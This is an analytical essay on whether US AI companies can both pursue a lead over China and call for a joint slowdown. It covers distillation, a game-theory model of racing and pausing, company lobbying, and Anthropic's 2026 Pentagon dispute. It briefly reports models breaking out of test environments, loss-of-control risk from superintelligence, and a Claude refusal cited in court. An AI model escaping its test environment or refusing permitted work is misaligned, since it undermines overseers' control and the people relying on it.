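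The remainder is encouragingly close to Epoch's seven months, but both estimates are uncertain. IFP had little evidence on distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's reported experiments with R1. Epoch dates models by their public release, although American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead for this reason, and also suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months. With both adjustments, the lag without drafting would be more than 15 months.

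Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model for programming still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese developers seem to have benefited from distillation most in programming, the skill an AI needs most to help build its successor.

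If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, it will slow when American progress does. If American companies held back each new model for six months of testing, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change, according to ChinaTalk. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

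American companies could slow down for longer without losing their lead if having less to follow also slowed Chinese developers. With American companies at half their current pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months if Chinese developers kept their pace and 28 months if they slowed to three-quarters of it, even without new chip controls. The three-quarters figure is hypothetical, and nobody has tested how Chinese developers would respond. But the claim that a leader can slow down for a time without being overtaken looks sound, and it seems to hold for the lead the United States already has. ChinaTalk concludes that Washington could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing. That weakens the case for widening the lead before slowing down.

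### What the leader could offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win decisively. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his argument that Chinese leaders would then know that "their only option is to come to the table". China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits.

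America would make this offer when it least needed China's agreement and China had most reason to fear that a much stronger United States would go back on its word. But if America made the offer earlier, Chinese leaders might still think they could win. An American who met Communist Party advisers in Beijing describes a similar suspicion in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When he brought up American and Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons, a counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

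Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development and to use the threat to get a mutual deal. But the threat helps in a bargain only if Washington would drop it once China agreed. Export controls could serve this purpose if American officials and the companies that lobby for the controls said what China would have to do to have them lifted. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while seeking coordination, which may be a sensible opening position but leaves unclear what Beijing would gain by agreeing.

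China can also apply pressure. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones and many components for American data centres, so Washington has to be cautious, as NDTV reported in September. The Trump administration has also been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry. An offer of more American chips may therefore not tempt Beijing.

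### The race as a game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study the problem in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute and has not been peer reviewed. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so it has a stake in showing that a pause is rational, but the formulas are simple enough to check.

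A leading state and a following state each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and maximise safety. Racing improves a state's chances of winning, but a state that wins this way has a 15% risk of losing control of the superintelligence. A state that pauses might still win later, and if it does, it wins safely. The researchers chose the 15% figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

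The outcome depends on four parameters:

- The capability gap measures how far ahead the leader is, combining computing power, research progress and the size of the economy. It is zero when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 a safe loss is worth as much as a safe win.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is compared with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. Both states bear this cost, whichever of them caused it.
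- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is that superintelligence can be built. When it is low, even a small gap almost settles who wins.

Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, while in Preemption, both race. In Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

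With a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.2, and W and C both equal to 1, the follower has a 27% chance of winning if both states pause, so pausing is worth 0.27 to it. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 44%. If it wins, it gains 1 with probability 85% and loses 1 with probability 15%. Racing is therefore worth 0.44 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.31, so the follower races. The leader does better by pausing whatever the follower does, so the outcome is Subversion.

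If C were 2, racing would be worth only 0.44 × (0.85 − 0.30), or 0.24, and the follower would pause too. The follower would also pause if C stayed at 1 and W fell to 0.7, because losing safely would then be worth something.

In general, the follower joins a leader's pause if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

Here s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, and P is the leader's chance of winning if both pause, which is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/σ)). A wider gap raises P, so the follower has to fear catastrophe more before it will pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the formulas give:

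| Gap | Follower's chance of winning if both pause | C at which the follower joins a pause | Outcome when C is 1 | Chance of catastrophe when C is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.76 | Trust: both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 1.19 | Preemption: both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 1.57 | Subversion: only the leader pauses | 7% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2.35 | Subversion: only the leader pauses | 1% |

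The gap has no units, so the table cannot show where a seven-month lead would fall. The table does show that a larger lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but harder to persuade the follower to join.

A large lead also reduces the danger, because a reckless follower that is far behind seldom wins. This is probably the preprint's best argument for Anthropic's position. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe might prefer a 1% risk with no agreement to a situation where both sides could pause but might both race. However, Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends once one state has superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own. The follower in their game also cannot attack or sabotage the leader, though a follower would be most tempted to do so when far behind.

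### Fear of catastrophe and the supply of chips

Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, used the preprint to criticize Amodei. He called "We Must Pace the Frontier" a "Subversion document" because in it Amodei expects China to keep racing and proposes export controls to stop it from catching up. According to Sinha, Subversion ends in the preprint's model when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, "not when its chip supply falls".

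Roussel and colleagues do not say this. They treat computing power as only one ingredient of the capability gap, so they do not discuss chip supply separately. They also give both states the same cost of catastrophe and leave differences in belief for later work. Sinha's inference is still correct under their formulas, because taking chips from the follower widens the gap, and at a gap of 0.2 or more that only makes the follower harder to persuade. But he overlooks that a wider gap also comes with a lower risk of catastrophe. The follower will also pause at a lower C if it has less to lose by coming second, so fear is not the only way out of Subversion.

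He makes a good practical point when he notes that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing. If the follower's fear of losing control decides whether a joint slowdown happens, then American companies that have watched their own models break out of test environments have some of the most persuasive evidence, and they could give it to Chinese scientists without waiting for a treaty.

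Fear of a catastrophe might not be enough to prevent a race, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats a catastrophe as harm that falls on everyone, whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a state compares moving first with waiting. That leaves only the fear of coming second, so both sides race. In the Leuven game the harm does not cancel out, because a winner that has paused avoids the catastrophe altogether.

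The better model depends on what Beijing believes about American developers. If Chinese leaders think an American superintelligence would escape control as easily as a Chinese one, they gain little safety by waiting. The Leuven formulas show a milder version of the problem. At a gap of 0.2, the follower pauses at a C of 1.57 if it trusts the leader to pause, but at 3.63 if it expects the leader to race. Letting Chinese officials confirm that American companies had slowed down might therefore do as much to bring about a Chinese pause as convincing them that AI is dangerous.

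Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, but almost all their evidence comes from the United States and Britain: open letters, American opinion polls, an order signed by President Biden, and the British AI safety summit. This may show that the United States is becoming more willing to pause, but it is little evidence of whether China is.

### Talk of a race that helps to start one

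American talk about the race can also affect what China does. When Trump says "Whoever wins AI, wins", he is in effect telling Beijing that W is 1. Confident forecasts that superintelligence is only a year or two away reduce the uncertainty. In the Leuven game, halving the uncertainty at a gap of 0.2 raises the C at which the follower would pause from 1.57 to 3.56, because sprinting improves the follower's chances much more when there is less uncertainty.

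Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. American companies and investors meant to persuade Washington, but Chinese leaders heard them too. If those leaders believed that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, she argued, they would either try harder to catch up or try to stop American development, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips or moving against Taiwan. Werner wrote that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage and that the United States should not aim for parity, but she objected to a public message that could make China more dangerous while it was still behind.

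Bauschard makes a related point about Amodei's plan, which treats the lead as a safety margin. Beijing might see the same lead as a sign that it has little time left to act, and act while it still can. The two governments may also disagree about how large the lead is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may judge the balance of power differently. American companies add to the uncertainty when they keep their best models to themselves for months.

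How much harm talk of a race does depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others into how American companies have used the idea of a race to ask for export controls, military partnerships and looser regulation. The article says the idea may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities and that it undermines cooperation. However, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and the Chinese government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither proves that China is racing to superintelligence, because the roadmap is one company's and a country can want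 to lead in AI products without trying to build superintelligence first.

There is better evidence that China responds to American actions than to American words. Werner says China's responses to American controls include export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. So a company that wants China to slow down should probably worry more about the controls it lobbies for than about the word "race", though it often uses that word to argue for them.

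### What would make the two messages compatible

A country that is behind and agrees to slow down also needs to know what the leader will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest find that the United States would have the most difficulty reassuring rivals if those rivals were certain that it alone would gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. Reassurance is easier if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten their survival. It is also easier if rivals expect to catch up eventually, because the reassurance then has to last only until they do.

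Almost everything that makes the lead message persuasive in Washington makes it harder to reassure Beijing. An American company seeking support for export controls will stress that the advantage could be decisive and lasting, but reassuring Beijing would mean stressing that it was limited and temporary. Patell and Guest also propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or even impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. The United States accepted limits of this general kind at points in the Cold War, when it deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. But a foreclosure guarantee would take away some of the military superiority that Amodei, in 2024, wanted a lead to provide.

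The two messages are compatible if the United States slows down alone. A company can ask Washington to protect the lead and promise to use it for safety, as long as the company does slow down. A unilateral slowdown does not need China's consent, and it may not need a much larger lead either, because of drafting, in which a follower advances partly by copying the leader.

AI companies can consistently call for both a US lead and a joint slowdown only if the lead has a limit and China can gain something by cooperating that it could not gain by racing. Washington would have to relax controls in return for restraint it could verify, and China would need some assurance that coming second would not mean submission. Amodei's coalition does not meet this condition, because China could not earn membership by slowing its developers. Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 but named no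 point at which the lead should stop growing. The terms Altman gave Fortune in September come closer because they would keep either country from pulling far ahead, but OpenAI would have to stop asking Washington for an open-ended lead.

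## What the companies ask of Washington

A company that wanted Washington to trade chip controls for a Chinese slowdown would eventually have to ask for it. Companies had an early chance in February 2025, when the White House science office invited advice on the AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that collected the answers, published 10,068 of them.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made their submissions public. Microsoft had not yet done so when Meyer (2025) compared the four companies in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, so he relied on a blog post by Brad Smith for Microsoft's views on chips.

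Much of the disagreement was about the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration had issued it that January to stop China from getting advanced American chips through other countries. It let fewer than 20 countries import the chips without limit, capped sales to most others, and kept China in a bottom tier under strict controls. The three published submissions compare as follows:

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
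|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one; seek global bans on Huawei chips | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less; faster licensing | Stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China; let middle-tier countries buy fewer chips without review |
| State AI laws | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal testing scheme | Override state laws on the most capable models | No request |
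| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work; resist stricter foreign rules | Protect training on publicly available work | No request |
| Energy | A national programme of power lines and pipelines; tax credits and loans | Faster permits and more power lines | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
| Government purchasing | Faster security approval; custom models for classified work | Simpler approval; systems that work with several suppliers | AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video |
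| Talks with Beijing | No request | No request | No request |

Smith's position on chips was close to OpenAI's. He wanted more countries in the top tier and more resources for the Commerce Department to check that the best chips went only to secure data centres. Microsoft's submission asked for investment in infrastructure, skills training and access to data, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

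OpenAI's submission mentions China, its government or its ruling party more than 30 times in 15 pages. Anthropic's mentions them six times in 10 pages, and Google's twice in 12, both times in a passage about patents. These counts are a poor guide to how hard each company wanted to press China, because Anthropic (2025) asked for the tightest chip controls of the three but usually wrote of "adversaries". In OpenAI's submission, Lehane mentioned China so often because he used it to support every group of requests, including those on copyright and on federal staff's use of AI.

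All three companies asked for some international arrangements, but with friendly countries. OpenAI proposed a "Compact for AI" in which allies would share standards for protecting data centres and compete with China's alliances. Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host large data centres with American chips.

Of the companies' proposals, Google's conflicts most with the idea of a global inspectorate. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked Washington to promote a norm of "home government" testing. American officials would test Gemini for dangers to national security, and other countries would accept the result without testing the model again. This would save Google a lot of duplicated work. But an auditor like the one Hassabis had proposed would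 need to examine American models on behalf of countries that did not trust American officials, and Google was asking Washington to discourage such examinations.

### One argument for opposite requests

Lighter rules, more training data and more electricity are meant to speed up American AI companies, while chip controls are meant to slow Chinese ones. People who believe that America must stay ahead can support either approach, and they can still disagree about how much safety regulation or foreign business is worth giving up.

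The companies drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model. Lehane took it as a warning about the American lead and argued that state laws and strict copyright would narrow it further because China would ignore both. If Chinese developers could train on everything and Americans could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test powerful models quickly, including American ones, and that developers should eventually be required to test their own if the evidence showed critical risks.

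Lehane's argument is too broad, since it would count against any rule that American companies obey and Chinese companies don't. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes OpenAI and Google as examples. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, objects that the speed gained from lighter rules cannot produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in 13 months. A small gap in test scores can still represent several months of development, so the figure doesn't show that the lead has nearly gone. His objection is also a weaker argument against chip controls, because a Chinese developer can copy a method much more easily than an advanced chip.

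Business interests explain some of the differences. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power around the world, so limits on foreign data centres cost them sales. Google complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Anthropic sells neither chips nor space in data centres, and its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked the Commerce Department to maintain and strengthen the controls. Two weeks later the Trump administration said it would withdraw the diffusion rule.

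OpenAI later changed its approach to state laws, though nothing suggested that China had become a weaker competitor. In May 2026 it joined Anthropic in supporting an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, Axios reported. Lehane said that if enough large states passed similar laws, they would in effect set a national standard. That same week, the Commerce Department estimated that a new DeepSeek model was only about eight months behind the best American ones. Lehane could fairly answer that he had objected to a patchwork of laws, and that similar laws are easier to obey. Still, the danger from China had been one of his main reasons for asking Congress to override the states, and OpenAI accepted state laws once Congress had failed to act and the states had begun to copy one another.

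### Anthropic's testimony to the Senate

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor Washington could control (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He said the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American designers' chips probably outnumbered China's by around a hundred to one. Chhabra had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, but he told the senators that the administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough.

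He made four recommendations, none of which involved talking to Beijing. He said Washington should keep chips such as Nvidia's H200 out of China, get allies to match its restrictions on chip-making equipment, and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad or using leading American models. He also said it should agree with like-minded countries on voluntary standards for trusted AI.

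The last recommendation comes closest to safety cooperation. Chhabra wanted developers to test their models before release and publish the results. But he also wanted the testing standards to build agreement among allies on the risks of Chinese models, and he expected the standards to make those countries prefer American models. His precedent was the Clean Network, a programme of the first Trump administration that urged other countries to keep Chinese equipment out of their telephone networks. Chinese officials would probably not see this as an invitation to cooperate.

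Chhabra also said that the Chinese Communist Party did not seek "complementarity or coexistence" with the United States, only dominance. If that is true, the coordination with Beijing that Amodei proposed nine months later would have little point. A Chinese reader of the testimony would find no sign that Anthropic wanted anything from China except that it stay behind. The subcommittee had asked how to counter China, and it might have stopped listening if Chhabra had used his time to recommend talks. But he could have added a sentence on preventing accidents without weakening the case for chip controls.

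The testimony shows that Anthropic was willing to argue against the administration's plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was closer to what Chhabra wanted on rented chips. By then, a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a suspected smuggler had given the department its own reason to act.

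### Lobbying and election money

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must file quarterly reports that give their total lobbying spending and list the issues and bills they discussed. They do not have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each issue. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million for 2025, up from about $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic in 2024. Google and Microsoft spent considerably more, though they also lobby on matters such as taxes and competition law.

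These totals show only that both younger companies came to care more about Washington. An entry for export controls looks the same whether the company wants them tightened, as Anthropic does, or loosened, as Nvidia does. A company that listed international AI standards might want rules that include China or exclude it. To learn a company's position, a rival government would have to compare its filings with what it told Congress in public.

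Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee wants one national set of AI rules and has argued that differing state laws would help China. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans.

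Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The group's stated aims included openness about how companies manage the risks of their models, protection for state laws unless Congress passed something stronger, and action against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also included export controls on AI chips, but not an agreement with China, so the gift supported efforts both to regulate AI safety at home and to widen the US lead over China.

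Axios reported that by May, committees aligned with OpenAI and Anthropic were spending millions of dollars against each other. They disagreed about how strictly America should regulate its own companies. Neither side was campaigning for a deal with Beijing, partly because candidates for Congress have little to do with negotiating one. The spending suggests that the companies and their executives considered domestic rules worth spending heavily on.

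### How much silence about Beijing proves

A Chinese official should not read too much into the absence of a request for talks with China in the March 2025 submissions. The White House had asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so even a company that wanted talks had reason to raise them another time. Suppose the official initially puts the chance that a company wants talks at 20%, and assumes that 10% of companies that want them would have asked for them in these submissions, compared with 2% of those that don't. If a company didn't ask, her estimate would fall to just under 19%. If it did, her estimate would rise to about 56%.

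The companies also raised many subjects that had little to do with dominance, which weakens the excuse. Google asked for a national privacy law and easier challenges to bad patents. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask Americans how they used AI. Either could have added a paragraph on a channel with China for reporting AI accidents, which the Trump administration set up the following year. Anthropic commented again when the finished plan came out in July 2025. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* named strict export controls and openness about AI development as the next steps, but not talks with China.

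The companies have put more effort into domestic safety law. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the government office that tested models, while its parent agency was losing staff to mass firings. On 15 September 2026, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI supported a framework for federal AI rules from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He said it also supported a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. NDTV Profit quoted him as saying, "Whatever we can get through." The House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, so a company could support almost any bill without expecting it to take effect soon.

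Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. If OpenAI kept supporting the bill in this stricter form, that would be better evidence of its priorities than the September briefing. The audits would also help in any talks with China, because American negotiators would know what their own companies were doing.

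Chip restrictions were closer to becoming law. By December, House leaders of both parties wanted to add some to the annual defence bill. One candidate was an updated version of the AI Overwatch bill, which Amodei has supported. It would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. A president who wanted to offer Beijing those chips in return for a slowdown would first need Congress to change the law. Anthropic could ask for a clause that lets the ban lapse if China accepts limits the United States can verify.

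## Defence and intelligence contracts as signals

While AI companies were asking Washington for chip controls, they were starting to work for the US military. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on military uses of its models from its usage policy, but kept a rule against using them to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work it approved of, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eighteen months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

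### From a ban to classified networks

| Date | Companies | Arrangement | Published ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Cloud computing for the Pentagon until 2028 | $9 billion between them |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Permission for US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models | None; the models are free |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon | Claude for intelligence and defence agencies, on systems cleared for secret data | None |
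| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI, Anduril | AI to help detect and stop attacking drones | None |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI | Prototypes for combat and office work | $200 million |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | AI systems for a range of Pentagon tasks | $200 million each |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff | None |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Models on the Pentagon's classified networks | None |

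Meta's decision to let American forces use Llama mattered less than the others. Llama's licence had barred military use, but anyone could download the model, and Reuters had reported three days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older version.

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, gave Anthropic access to systems that few AI companies could reach. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons, but its project with OpenAI was for defence against drones. Google signed its agreement five months after dropping its pledge not to build weapons.

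Anthropic, the company that spoke most about the dangers of AI, was the first of these developers to work on classified networks. It says it began working there for American forces in June 2024. The Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, national security agencies also had Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for them.

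### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered Pentagon staff to put the "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

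Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it considers essential.

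Amodei refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The law lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said that current models were too unreliable to choose targets alone. But he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to American defence, and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

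On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, and promised to sue. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

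### What OpenAI accepted

Altman announced OpenAI's classified agreement late on the day of the ban, with the same two limits that Anthropic had insisted on, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. The limits follow that permission and depend largely on existing law.

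Under the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban them. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. However, the excerpts it published give a version date only for the directive.

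OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had complained about such purchases four days earlier. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

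OpenAI relied on technical limits too. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety filters that it controls, and OpenAI employees with security clearances help the government use them. The company argues that keeping the models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on board. This restriction is a real obstacle, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a distant data centre. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI told the government that it should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

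### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's case had relied on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company had no access to Claude once it was running on military systems. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

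The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, upholding Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the law does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions, and it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

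The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Lin had found nothing to suggest that anyone there suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic handled the problem.

The dispute was still open in late November. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the exclusion from Pentagon work remains in force. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds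 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

Anthropic and the government kept working together in the meantime. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and discussed collaboration with the White House. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), after Anthropic won in court in California, a spokesperson said the company still wanted to work with the government on national security.

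### Why a small contract can matter

The Pentagon agreements were small relative to most of the companies' revenue. Each allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million. If it had spent the full amount in one year, this would have equalled about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in June 2025 (a month's revenue multiplied by 12), less than 4% of Anthropic's that August, and about 0.06% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. It would have been a large sum for xAI, which expected revenue of around $500 million in 2025. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, equal to less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue at the time.

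A Chinese official would learn more from how the armed forces use the models than from these sums, which suggest that the companies could easily do without the Pentagon. Before the ban, the armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that they also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Beijing would find that more alarming than a contract ceiling, because it suggests that the technology is already part of how America uses force.

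The armed forces had also come to depend on Anthropic. Trump wrote that the government didn't need the company, but he gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude and threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition. Anthropic also depended on the government more than the ceiling on its agreement suggests. It estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the agreement's value, because defence contractors would have to drop Claude and other customers might follow. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcement. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep the US government satisfied, even if it calls for international cooperation when speaking abroad.

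Defence and intelligence contracts are weak evidence of whether a company is sincere about safety cooperation, because a company that fears AI may also want its own country's forces to have good tools. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company would accept binding limits, and expects 70% of willing companies and 80% of unwilling ones to take Pentagon work. Learning that the company has a Pentagon contract should lower her estimate only to 18%.

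Contracts matter more for her other estimate, of what the American government would do with the technology, because the government can use a model it has bought regardless of the seller's views on arms control. In February, the government had an agreement with a competitor within hours of banning Anthropic, which also showed how little one company's objections can achieve.

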